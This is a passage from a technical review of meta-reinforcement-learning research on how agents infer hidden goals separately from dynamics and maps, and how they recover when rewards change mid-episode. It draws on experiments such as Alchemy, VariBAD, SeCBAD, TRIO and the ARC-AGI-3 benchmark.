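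The network also had an easier job than the agents in the other experiments, because it never had to decide how to look for the reward and every goal was a single location. Fang and Rajan report what happened to its map in the grid without rewards, but not how it behaved there. Their main analysis covers the best of several training runs for each type of task.

### Hiding the rules and the goal together

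DeepMind's agent AdA had to infer the rules for combining objects but always received its goal. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same kind of world as a much faster grid game that hides both the rules and the goal, so the agent has to find out by trial and error which objects combine and what earns reward. The paper's baseline agents, trained in the style of RL², failed to solve many of the harder tasks.

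A low score in such a game could mean that the agent didn't infer the rules, didn't infer the goal, or inferred both but planned badly. The rules may also be evidence about the goal, as they are in the original XLand.

An earlier game, *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), shows how researchers can locate the step that fails. The agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. The hidden "chemistry", which determines what each potion does to each stone, changes between episodes, but the agent's aim stays the same. Two strong agents did little better than a strategy of using potions at random.

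The difficulty might have been in seeing or handling the stones, so they also tried a symbolic version of the game without graphics or movement. That barely helped. But when they gave an agent in the symbolic version the true chemistry as an extra input, its score rose sharply. The agent could plan with the chemistry once it knew it, so it had failed at inferring the chemistry from experience, which is dynamics inference. The same method would work for goals. An experimenter could give the agent the goal and measure how much its score improves, then do the same with the rules.

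### Separate variables for reward and dynamics

PEARL and VariBAD encode everything they infer in one set of numbers. An alternative is to use separate variables for reward and dynamics. A designer could then read the agent's belief about the goal directly, and the agent could combine a familiar goal with familiar physics even if it had never encountered them together. For instance, a robot might train on icy floors with a target on the left and on dry floors with a target on the right. With a single variable, it might learn only these two combinations, whereas separate variables would at least let it represent "icy floor, target on the right".

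Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) trained separate modules for dynamics and reward in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, reusing the trained encoder in new environments helped learning there.

In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let hidden factors affect both the dynamics and the reward. Earlier work on hidden-parameter models assumed that a few unknown physical factors differ between environments while the reward structure stays the same. Their agent learns a model of the dynamics and the reward, infers the hidden variables from experience, and uses the model to plan. One version has separate hidden variables for dynamics and reward. In simulated robot tasks, it adapted within a single episode to combinations of dynamics and reward that it had not trained on, and also to new rewards.

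This is good evidence that an agent can infer goals and dynamics together and recombine them, but weaker evidence that each variable contains only the information it is named for. If heavier robots usually had slower target speeds in training, a network could store the robot's weight in the reward variable and still score well until a heavy robot had to run fast.

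## How can an experiment vary the reward separately from physics and map?

Suppose an agent has been collecting a reward from a room and then stops going there. It may have inferred that the door is locked, which is a fact about the layout, or that the room no longer gives a reward, which is a fact about the goal. The agent would stay away in both cases, so we can't tell from this behavior which inference it made. A test has to create a situation where a locked door and an empty room call for different actions.

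### One behavior fits many goals and beliefs

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who control a machine while holding mistaken beliefs about how it moves. They assume that a person in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

T is the probability that the person gives to each next state s′, which may differ from the true probability. R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ discounts the future. An observer sees only the actions, which depend on Q. If Q falls for "go to the room", the observer can't tell from the actions whether the person has lowered T (they think the door won't open) or expects less reward inside.

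Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by first estimating T, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, on tasks with known rewards, and then using it to infer rewards on other tasks. The first step needs several tasks because if a person only ever heads for one target, their actions also fit a belief that every action leads straight to it. In a simulated grid world, this method recovered accurate rewards, while a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did much worse, though better than chance.

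Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and their estimated beliefs described a slower game than the real one. Software then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to intend. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. This suggests the estimated beliefs were roughly right, although the software also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have helped by itself.

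Behavior can depart from what a goal requires for reasons other than false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), a "planner" is whatever turns a reward function into behavior, including all of a person's errors and biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behavior given a suitable planner. For example, the same actions could come from a person who wants nothing and follows fixed rules, or from one who is rewarded for exactly those actions and chooses them perfectly.

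Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any complete explanation has to generate the observed behavior, and the two explanations in the last paragraph need almost nothing beyond a description of that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and errors takes more information, so a preference for simplicity makes it less likely to be chosen. They also show that pairing a reversed planner with the opposite reward gives an explanation about as simple as the true one.

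The ambiguity is milder if an observer knows that an agent acts optimally. Watching the agent under every possible dynamics then determines its reward function, apart from differences of scale that don't change its preferences. Changing the physics and the map can therefore help researchers identify an agent's goal, but only if they also have evidence of how competent the agent is.

### A probe for a locked door and an empty room

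Researchers who train an agent can rerun it from the same memory state and change one thing at a time. Suppose room A is four steps to the left and has been giving a reward of 1, while room B is four steps to the right and gives 0.5. Each step reduces the reward by 0.05, so a trip to A is normally worth 0.80 and a trip to B 0.30. In this episode, the agent went to B. The table gives the value of each trip under the two explanations, in the original corridor and in two altered versions that the agent can see in full.

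| Corridor | If the agent has inferred that A is locked | If the agent has inferred that A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A is out of reach, B is worth 0.30: goes to B | A is worth −0.20, B 0.30: goes to B |
| With a second, open route to A, six steps long | A is worth 0.70, B 0.30: goes to A | A is worth −0.30, B 0.30: goes to B |
| With the route to B lengthened to 12 steps | A is out of reach, B is worth −0.10: stays put | A is worth −0.20, B −0.10: stays put |

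The second route separates the two inferences. But an agent might also go to B out of habit, because it always turns right after a disappointment, and it would ignore the second route too. The longer route to B tests for this habit, since an agent that weighs distance against reward would stay where it is.

Researchers have to keep the agent's memory intact in these tests because it stores any inference about the door or the room. If they erased it, they would be testing how the agent behaves at the start of an episode.

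### Varying the goal and the surroundings in training

To find out which kind of training produces goal inference, researchers need to vary the training as well as probe the trained agents. They can train one group of agents for each combination of a fixed or varied goal with fixed or varied surroundings, then test every group, changing only one thing in each test. Varying dynamics and layout separately raises the number of groups from four to eight.

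The earlier corridor, with each end five steps from the start, illustrates what such an experiment might find. Reaching the rewarded end gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each move subtracts 0.05, and the two movement keys may be swapped. The table is based on the assumption that each group learns only what its training rewards.

| Training | Test with the reward at the right end, keys normal | Test with the keys swapped, reward at the left end |
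|---|---|---|
| Left end always pays, keys always normal | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Left end always pays, keys swapped in half the episodes | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| Left end pays in 80% of episodes, keys always normal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left end pays in 80% of episodes, keys swapped in half | 0.25 | 0.65 |

We can compare the top two rows in the reward test to find out whether randomizing the dynamics alone teaches agents to infer a goal. If practice with swapped keys also taught agents to look for a new goal, the second group would score 0.25 instead of −0.25. We can't learn this from the physics test or the training scores.

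In the third row, the agents reach the reward in the swapped-keys test without learning anything about the keys. They press "left" five times, find nothing at the wrong end, and press "right" ten times. They succeed 100% of the time, as do the agents in the bottom row, and differ only in taking a longer route. An agent's search for its goal can therefore hide its failure to infer the dynamics.

Varying both the reward's location and the key mapping can also remove the reason to infer one of them. If each end gave the reward in half the episodes, an agent could press one key until it reached a wall and then press the other. It would average 0.50 whether or not the keys were swapped, and knowing about the swap would not improve its score. If the left end gave the reward in 80% of episodes, inferring whether the keys were swapped would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.60. Before training an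 agent, researchers should check that each factor still changes the best action when the other one varies.

The goal test should include one goal that the varied-goal groups have practised and one that they haven't. Otherwise, success could mean that an agent can infer goals in general or only that it can recognize a familiar one. Each group also needs many training runs, because Lange and Sprekeler found that identically trained networks could differ in whether they explored at all.

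### What each kind of agent should do

The table shows how the four kinds of agent that can look alike in training should respond to these tests. It assumes that every agent has learned to adapt to new physics and maps, and that the researchers make the change between episodes, after clearing the agent's memory.

| What changes | Fixed-goal agent | Told-goal agent | Agent that infers its goal from rewards | Agent that infers its goal from another cue |
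|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | Pursues the old goal | Pursues the stated goal, which is now unrewarded | Searches, then pursues the newly rewarded goal | Pursues the goal that the cue indicates, which is now unrewarded |
| Only the physics | Adjusts its movements and pursues the same goal | Adjusts its movements and pursues the stated goal | Adjusts its movements while searching for the rewarded goal | Adjusts its movements and pursues the goal that the cue indicates |
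| Only the map | Finds a new route to the same goal | Finds a new route to the stated goal | Explores the new map and finds the rewarded goal | Finds a new route to the goal that the cue indicates |

All four should eventually collect the reward in the bottom two rows, so success there is no evidence of goal inference.

The map test can still expose a wrong fixed goal. If an agent learned in training to reach a place rather than an object, moving the object reveals this, as it did in CoinRun. The agent then fails because it has the wrong goal, not because it inferred the wrong layout, even though only the layout changed.

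Run and Ding argue that average reward and success on new tasks are not enough to show that an agent adapts to change, and that different changes require different kinds of adaptation. When the reward changes, the agent has to reinterpret the feedback it gets, and when the dynamics change, it has to revise what it expects its actions to do. An average over both kinds of test can hide complete failure on one.

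### Other explanations for a result

Even when only the reward changes, an agent may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to goal inference. For example, it can pass because the map or the visible rules reveal the goal, as the rules do in XLand. Researchers can check for this by training a separate classifier to predict the goal from the opening view and from a record of the agent's movements with the rewards removed. If the classifier does better than chance, something other than reward indicates the goal. Pairing every map with every goal prevents the map from revealing the goal.

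The dynamics may also have been correlated with the reward in training, as when heavier robots usually have slower target speeds. Researchers should train on every combination of weight and target speed equally often. Drawing the two independently is usually enough with many simulations, but with only a few, heavy robots could get slow targets by chance. If the agent is already trained, researchers can test it on combinations that were rare in training, such as a heavy robot with a fast target.

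An agent may fail because it never reached the new reward. To check, researchers can start it next to the new reward, or put into its memory a record of a walk that ends there, much as Fang and Rajan did with their transformers. If it then returns to the new reward in later trials, it can infer the goal but doesn't explore well enough to find the reward on its own. If it still goes to the old one, poor exploration doesn't explain the failure.

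The new goal may also be too hard to reach. An agent that learned to pick up cubes may infer that it now has to balance a ball and still fail. The best comparison is a similar agent that is told the new goal and has practised it, because its score shows how much reward is attainable with the same body and time limit. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun by counting how often agents died or got stuck on levels with the coin mostly in its usual place. This measured lack of skill separately from pursuit of the wrong goal.

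Finally, the agent, like the puck-pushing arm, may never receive its reward as an input. In that case, researchers can train a matching agent that differs only in having a reward channel. They should also look for indirect signs of reward, such as the episode ending, a new subgoal or an on-screen score counter.

### When logged data can't show which task was which

The same ambiguity can enter an agent through its training data. In *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) start with the complete training logs of many ordinary agents, each of which learned a different task. They want to use only these logs to train one new agent that can work out which task it faces and adapt.

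Suppose one delivery driver's logs show only paid trips to the hospital, and another's show only paid trips to the station. The drivers may have had different goals. Or it may be that both places would have paid either driver, and the drivers had different habits. The logs fit both explanations because neither driver tried the other's destination.

Dorfman and colleagues call data ambiguous if a single task, with two different policies, could have produced the logs of two different tasks. They prove that the data are not ambiguous if, for every pair of tasks, the two tasks' logs share a state-action pair on which the tasks differ in reward or transition probabilities. In the example, both drivers would have to visit the hospital, and only one would be paid.

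Designers can get such data in two ways. They can run each agent's policy in the other agents' tasks as well as its own, which Dorfman and colleagues call policy replaying. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the designers know the reward functions, they can instead use reward relabelling, which means copying an agent's log from one task and replacing its rewards with those it would have received in another. The first driver's trip to the hospital then appears twice, once with payment and once without. Only the rewards distinguish the two copies, so the new agent has to use them to tell the tasks apart.

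Relabelling works because a different reward would not have changed where a recorded trip went. Different brakes might have changed it, so researchers would have to run the policies again to study a change in dynamics. The puck-pushing arm also learned from relabelled records, but it received its target as an input, while the agent in this method has to infer its goal.

Dorfman and colleagues tested these remedies in seven environments. Five varied only the reward, and two varied only the transitions.

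| What varied | Environments | Effect of relabelling or replaying |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal location that gives a reward only nearby | A grid, a point robot and a simulated ant that each search for it | Performance was poor without it |
| A reward that differs almost everywhere | A cheetah's target speed, a robot arm reaching for an unseen target | Little |
| The position of the only exit from a round room | A point robot | Performance was poor without it |
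| Wind | A point robot heading for a fixed goal | Little |

The results depended on whether the logs of different tasks overlapped, not on whether the reward or the physics varied. Cheetahs with different target speeds pass through many of the same states and receive different rewards in them, so the tasks can already be told apart from their logs. When agents each go straight to their own hidden goal, their logs don't contain shared states with different rewards.

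Dorfman and colleagues plotted the new agent's belief about the goal in a task where a point robot searches a semicircle. With relabelled data, the belief started spread evenly over the semicircle and narrowed to the right place as the robot searched. Without relabelling, it settled on the first point of the semicircle that the robot visited. Every agent in the logs had gone to a place that gave it reward, so the new agent had learned that wherever it went must be the goal.

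Relabelling did not make up for narrow data. The ant averaged a return of 171.8 when the logged agents had started from random positions over a large area, but 99.2 when they had always started from the same position. Because no environment varied both the reward and the transitions, these experiments don't show that an agent can infer rewards and transitions separately.

When agents can practise during training, the same kind of relabelling can also help them learn from less experience. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it this way, and reports that choosing which task to relabel for works better than picking one at random.

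### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

When an agent does badly in a new situation, researchers need to know whether it is pursuing a different goal or is lost. Langosco and colleagues formalized this distinction by adapting an earlier method that classifies systems as agents or devices. In this method, an agent is a system whose path makes sense as an attempt to reach a goal, while a device follows a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action.

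The method compares two probabilities for a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take this path. The second runs over possible rules d. In both, η is the prior probability of each candidate. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent gets low reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal.

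The test used a 20 × 20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. The candidate devices could detect only whether the next square in the direction of their last move was a wall, an empty square, the start or the goal. Both models allowed for random moves. Scripts, not trained networks, generated the four types of path. In the two middle columns of the table, a lower number means a more probable path.

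| Scripted path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new start, until the path meets a memorized route (lack of skill) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

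The method correctly separates the path that goes competently to the wrong place from the one that wanders. This result is weaker evidence about real agents, whose paths are less tidy. Langosco and colleagues also say that sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

It also doesn't detect goal inference by itself, since an agent that worked out the goal and one that always had it would both count as agents. Researchers would have to apply the method to each trial separately and see whether the most probable goal changes when the reward does. The ambiguity between goals and beliefs also remains. In the example with rooms A and B, an agent that wrongly thought A was locked would walk straight to B, and a calculation based on the true map would probably give B as its goal.

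### ARC-AGI-3, where the rules and the goal are both hidden

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of small puzzle games that gives players neither the rules nor the win condition. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player meets its win condition. The first level is easy and introduces the game. The players of most interest are language models, which have to adapt during the game while their weights stay fixed.

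The foundation lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning and carrying out a solution. But the benchmark measures all of them with one number, based on how many actions the player takes. The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number taken by a typical successful person. The ratio h / a counts as at most 1.15. Later levels have more weight, and a level that the player doesn't complete scores zero.

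Suppose a person needs 20 actions for a level. One model uses 20 actions to find out what the keys do, then solves the level in 20 more. Another understands the keys immediately but uses 20 actions pursuing the wrong win condition before solving the level in 20 more. Both take 40 actions and score 25%. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need. A model that has learned every rule but not the win condition by then scores zero, as does one that has learned nothing.

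A low score doesn't show which inference failed. A high score is more informative because a player can't complete many levels without acting on roughly the right win condition. Except for some introductory levels, the designers accepted only those that random play solves less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) provide a partial breakdown in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing the 25 public games and compared the recordings with the published reasoning of language models that had a harness, which is extra software that helps a model store its experience, build a model of the game or plan. Their counts cover only completed games.

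| What Liu and colleagues counted | 144 human playthroughs | 119 language model playthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about how the game works | 15 (11 later corrected) | 593 (451 later corrected) |
| Statements of not understanding a rule, with no explanation to offer | 79 | 29 |
| Occasions when the player had not determined the level's goal | 57 (36 with at least one candidate goal) | 83 (79 with at least one candidate goal) |
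| Failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal | 1,002 (916 followed by recovery) | 822 (728 followed by recovery) |

Language models were unsure of the goal about 0.7 times per playthrough, compared with 0.4 times for people. When they were unsure, they nearly always had specific candidate goals in mind. In one game, a model wrote that the goal was unknown, tried aligning a shape with a target and fitting it into a template, and used the results to identify the win condition. This is direct evidence that the model was trying to infer its goal.

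The table doesn't show that language models are worse at inferring rules than goals, even though 593 is much larger than 83. The rule row counts wrong conclusions, while the goal row counts uncertainty and would miss a model that confidently pursued the wrong goal. The analysis also seems to count some win conditions as rules, since one of its examples of recognizing a rule early is a player identifying the green endpoint as the goal. Liu and colleagues add that models write down explicit claims more often than people say them aloud, which makes the models' mistakes easier to count. The counts also leave out every unfinished game, so they can't show what makes a model fail.

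They also found that, after recognizing all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95.1 actions on average to finish it, and the models with harnesses needed 49.2. All of these actions count towards the benchmark score, although many probably went on planning and execution.

Scores have risen very quickly. At release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a set of games that the foundation keeps private. In July, the foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for that model. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, which is the figure to compare between models. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of past play, so much of its shortfall on the standard harness probably came from how it kept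 track of its experience.

A score of 99.9% means that the model worked out what to do in almost every game, including what counted as winning. This is strong evidence that a system can infer rules and goals together. The score doesn't show how much of the goal inference came from level endings, which act as a reward, and how much came from guessing the designers' intentions from how the game looks. The foundation's standard instructions also tell the model that its goal is to win, so we could describe it as a told-goal agent that has to find out what winning involves. A model that succeeds at this might still accept an instruction that names the wrong win condition.

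Researchers could separate the two inferences as they did with Alchemy, by telling the model the rules, the win condition or both, and counting how many actions this saves. They could then use pairs of games with the same rules and opening screen but different win conditions to test whether the model infers the goal from what happens during play or guesses it from the screen.

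## What happens when the goal changes during an episode?

The tests in the previous section changed the reward between episodes and cleared the agent's memory first. If the reward changes during an episode, the agent's memory still holds evidence about the old goal, and the agent has to notice that this evidence is out of date. This makes the test harder and its results easier to misread. An agent that keeps heading for the old goal may have a fixed goal, or it may have inferred the old goal correctly and have no reason to think that goals ever change.

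### Measuring the drop and the recovery

Researchers let the agent act until its score levels off. Then, without resetting anything, they change only the reward or only the dynamics, and record how far the score falls and how long it takes to recover. In a test like this, the robot hand slowed down after the physics changed and then recovered.

Run and Ding give a precise definition of recovery time. If the change happens at time t₀, it is

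T(α) = the smallest k ≥ 0 for which (1/w) Σ J(t₀ + k + i) ≥ α × (1/w) Σ J*(t₀ + k + i)

Both sums run over i from 0 to w − 1. J is the agent's score at each time, and J* is the score of an oracle that always knows the current environment. Each average covers w scores, and α is the fraction of the oracle's score that counts as recovered. Suppose an agent earns 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 in the five trials after a change, while the oracle earns 1 in every trial. With w = 3 and α = 0.8, the agent's three-trial average is 0.17 starting from the first trial, 0.5 from the second and 0.83 from the third, so the recovery time is 2.

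The definition works only for positive scores. If every step carries a penalty and the oracle averages −10, then 0.8 times its score is −8, which no agent can reach. Researchers then have to shift the scores or set a limit on the gap between the agent's score and the oracle's.

Run and Ding point out that an agent that recovers immediately after each change can have the same average reward as one that fails badly after each change but does well in between. They recommend dynamic regret, which adds up the gap between the oracle and the agent over the whole run and so reflects both how far performance drops and how long the drop lasts.

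The same agent should also complete a run of equal length in which nothing changes, because performance can drop late in a run simply because the run is long, as it did for RL² in the grid world.

### Announced and unannounced changes

Run and Ding classify a change by its source, its pattern over time and how easily the agent can observe it. In their notation, "reward/abrupt/partial" is a sudden change of reward that the agent can detect only from what happens over several steps. "Dynamics/recurring/latent" means that the physics keeps returning to earlier versions, with no sign of which one is current. "Action/abrupt/explicit" covers a sudden change in what the buttons do that the agent learns about from a message.

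What matters most is whether the agent is told about the change. If a dispatcher phones the delivery driver with a new address, she only has to follow an instruction. If the hospital stops paying without warning, she has to work out from the missing payments that something has changed, and then where the parcels should go now. Run and Ding make the same point about benchmarks. If a clear signal announces every change, success mostly shows that the agent can use the signal. Only an unannounced change of reward tests whether an agent infers its goal from reward.

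They also argue that domain randomization does not test adaptation to change, and distinguish three cases. If the task changes only between episodes and the agent gets a clear description each time, the test measures how well it follows descriptions across tasks. If the task changes partway through an episode but the researchers reset the agent's history when it does, the test measures how quickly the agent works out a new task from scratch. If the task changes partway and the agent keeps its history, it has evidence from before and after the change and must decide which of it still applies. An agent could do well on thousands of new simulations and fail when one of them changes halfway through. Another could cope with changes in one narrow environment but be unable to handle a new one.

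Run and Ding recommend pairing a test in which the agent should discard old evidence with one in which it should reuse that evidence. For example, the reward could move from room A to room B and later return to A. An agent that remembers only its last few steps may handle the move to B very well but will have to discover A again.

### Inferring the goal once and holding to it

Suppose one of two places is the goal. Visiting the goal earns a reward with probability 0.9, and visiting the other place earns one with probability 0.1. The agent starts out considering both places equally likely to be the goal, then visits place A ten times and receives a reward every time. Each reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, after the ten visits.

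The reward then moves to B. If the agent assumes that the goal never changes within an episode, each unrewarded visit to A divides the odds by 9, and it takes ten such visits to return to even odds. If the agent had made 50 typical visits before the change (45 rewarded and 5 unrewarded), it would need about 50 more. The agent reasons correctly from a false assumption, and its recovery takes about as long as the period before the change.

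Now suppose the agent expects the goal to switch places with probability 0.05 between visits. If its probability for A after one visit is p, its probability before the next is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

This limits how confident the agent can become. After ten rewarded visits, it gives A a probability of 0.993, and further rewarded visits hardly raise it. One unrewarded visit lowers the probability to 0.65 and a second lowers it to 0.16, so the agent switches after two. It would also switch after two if it expected changes with a probability of only 1 in 80. Switching this quickly causes some false alarms, because a place that is still the goal gives two unrewarded visits in a row 1% of the time.

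Most of the goal-inferring agents described so far trained in episodes or trials where the goal did not change. Training gave them no reason to expect a change, so even a well-trained one may behave much like the agent that needs ten unrewarded visits. The problem is worse when rewards are deterministic. If the goal cell in VariBAD's grid moved after the agent had found it, the missing reward on the agent's next visit to the old cell would contradict every possibility it had learned to consider.

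So a failure to switch does not prove that the goal is fixed. Erasing the agent's memory just after the change helps to separate the explanations:

| Agent | Reward moves, memory kept | Reward moves, memory erased |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Keeps going to the old place | Keeps going to the old place |
| Infers its goal and assumes it won't change | Keeps going to the old place for a long time | Searches and finds the new place |
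| Infers its goal and expects changes | Switches after a few unpaid visits | Searches and finds the new place |

It is best to return the agent to a normal starting position when erasing its memory, because during training its memory was never empty in the middle of an episode.

Researchers can also vary when the goal changes. If recovery takes two visits whether the reward moves after 5 visits or 80, the agent expects changes. If recovery takes longer the later the change comes, the agent is probably treating all its evidence as if it came from one unchanging goal. Fixed-goal agents don't recover, no matter when the change comes.

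A quick switch can also mislead, because an agent might leave any place that gives no reward once, without estimating which place is the goal. It would recover faster than the careful agent, but it would also leave the right place after 10% of its visits, which would be visible in the comparison run where the goal doesn't change.

### Agents trained to expect a change

An agent that expects changes has to work out which part of its record describes the current goal. SeCBAD, the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, introduced, does this explicitly. It assumes that hidden conditions stay the same for a random length of time and then change abruptly. At each step, it estimates how many steps have passed since the last change, g, and combines the beliefs that go with each answer:

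belief about c = Σ_g P(g | whole record) × q(c | last g steps)

Here c is the hidden condition and q is a network's belief about c based only on the last g steps. If the newest reward is unlikely under the old goal, a small g becomes more probable and older evidence counts for less. In practice, SeCBAD uses only the most probable g.

Chen and colleagues first isolated the effect of this rule in a 4 × 5 grid with a hidden goal cell, which gave rewards more often than the other cells but not always. They moved two agents along the same path, so that both saw the same evidence, and calculated each agent's beliefs exactly. The agent that assumed one goal per episode took longer to notice that the goal had moved, because it first needed enough evidence to outweigh its old belief.

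Networks were then trained on five tasks with simulated animals, in which only the reward changed: the target direction, speed or position shifted without warning during the episode. SeCBAD scored higher than VariBAD and two other methods, a plain recurrent network and one that assumes conditions can change at every step. Those two did fairly well when a single step could reveal the new target, as with a cheetah's speed, and clearly worse when it took several steps.

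VariBAD trained on the same changing tasks, so lack of practice doesn't explain its failure. Chen and colleagues attribute it to VariBAD's training, in which the belief has to predict the whole record of the episode. If the goal has had n values, only about 1/n of the record fits the current one, and the network learns something like an average. Their results are consistent with this explanation. When they lengthened episodes from 100 steps to 500 and kept the typical time between changes the same, VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of changes grew, while SeCBAD's stayed nearly the same.

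One episode of the simulated ant task shows how an agent acts on an averaged goal. The ant earns reward for speed in a hidden direction and loses some for sideways movement. Each time the direction changed, SeCBAD's ant slowed down, turned and sped up again. The ants trained with the other three methods soon stayed near one spot. They probably hadn't inferred their goal at all, because an agent that has no idea of the direction should stand still. If all directions are equally likely, the expected gain from moving is zero, and the sideways penalty makes it a loss.

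SeCBAD also needs an assumption about how often changes happen. Chen and colleagues found that it performed about as well with a rough guess of 1 in 80 per step as with a more accurate estimate. The evidence for a change was usually strong enough to outweigh the guess, as it was in the example with two places.

In another task, the agent sets the data rate of a video call while the network's capacity changes. SeCBAD performed almost as well as an agent that could observe the true conditions. But a change in capacity alters both how the network responds and, because capacity is part of the reward formula, how the agent earns reward. We therefore can't tell from the result which of the two the agent tracked.

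### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, studied a milder kind of change, in which each task stays fixed while the agent works on it and then changes. Their method, TRIO, estimates the hidden condition of each task, fits a curve to the estimates so far, and uses the curve to predict the next condition. The agent starts the next task with this prediction as its belief. They train the network that infers the condition with both correct and deliberately wrong starting beliefs, so it learns to correct mistaken ones.

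In a minigolf game, only the friction of the ground changed. The agent loses 1 point for each stroke that leaves the ball short and 100 for hitting it past the hole. When friction rose steadily and then dropped sharply, as if staff had repaired the course, TRIO predicted that it would keep rising and hit the ball past the hole. It recovered within a few episodes.

In their simulated-animal tasks, Poiani and colleagues changed only the reward. An ant had to reach a hidden position, which jumped to the opposite side of the area after about 20 tasks. TRIO's score dropped and recovered in "a handful of episodes". A cheetah's target speed jumped from 0.15 to 1.125 and later fell to 0.75. Its score dropped after the first change but not the second, because it recognized the second change while still speeding up towards 1.125. The size of a drop therefore depends partly on whether the agent passes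 the new goal on its way to the old one, so measuring a single change may be misleading.

The comparison methods, VariBAD and RL², started each task with no belief about it, so an old goal couldn't mislead them. However, they had to explore every time. VariBAD began each minigolf task with a soft stroke to test the ground, which was wasted when friction was high. TRIO avoids this exploration as long as the changes are predictable.

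| Experiment | What changed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (Chen and colleagues) | Reward only | During the episode | The agent that assumed a single goal was slower to notice |
| Simulated animals (Chen and colleagues) | Reward only | During the episode | SeCBAD beat the other methods, and VariBAD got worse with more changes |
| Video call (Chen and colleagues) | Network conditions and the reward that depends on them | During the episode | SeCBAD came close to an agent that could observe the conditions |
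| Minigolf (Poiani and colleagues) | Dynamics only | Between tasks, belief carried over | A drop after a sudden fall in friction, then recovery in a few episodes |
| Simulated animals (Poiani and colleagues) | Reward only | Between tasks, belief carried over | A drop after most sudden changes, then recovery in a handful of episodes |

These results show that agents can learn to follow changes of either kind, but not which kind is easier to follow, because neither study changed the reward and the dynamics separately for the same agent.

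A goal can also change in a way the agent can learn to predict. Opening a door means reaching for the handle, grasping it, turning it and pulling, and each stage may be rewarded only after the previous one is complete. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *OCEAN* that a single task variable, held constant for the whole episode as in PEARL, can't represent this. Their agent has one variable for the whole task, inferred from earlier episodes, and another for the current stage, which a recurrent network updates as the agent acts. An agent trained on such tasks learns to look for a new goal after each success. That would not prepare it for a goal that stops giving reward without warning, because the evidence of that change is a failure.

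Methods that adapt from a long record of experience face the same problem, because old successes remain in the record. Run and Ding report that recent work on lifelong and continual in-context reinforcement learning has begun to measure recovery after a change, but that the field still has no common standard for reporting it.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of change more directly in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. They taught people that one starting point led through a middle point to a large reward, and another led through a different middle point to a small one. People then began only from the middle points. For some, the two rewards had swapped, while for others the rewards were the same but each middle point now led to the other's ending. Both changes made the better starting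 point the worse one, although nobody had been back to either starting point. When asked again, people changed their preferences after both kinds of change, but more after the change in rewards.

The paper's explanation depends on how people store what they know. Suppose a person remembers, for each starting point, how often it leads to each later point, and separately how much each later point is worth. The value of a start s is then

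V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting at s, and R is the reward at s′. Suppose the two end states give rewards of 10 and 1. If the rewards swap, the person updates R, and the values of both starting states are immediately correct. If the routes swap, M for the starting states is out of date because the person has not travelled from them since, so the start that used to lead to 10 still seems to be worth 10. Someone who relied only on the stored M would adjust fully to new rewards and not at all to new routes, while someone who planned each step afresh would adjust equally to both. People fell between these two patterns, which suggests that they combine the two methods.

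This design is useful for artificial agents because both changes reverse the same choice, so the difference in adjustment can't come from one change mattering more. An agent that recovers quickly from changed rewards may do so because it stores rewards separately from routes, not because it is good at finding out what the new rewards are. The people in this experiment saw the new rewards before they had to choose.

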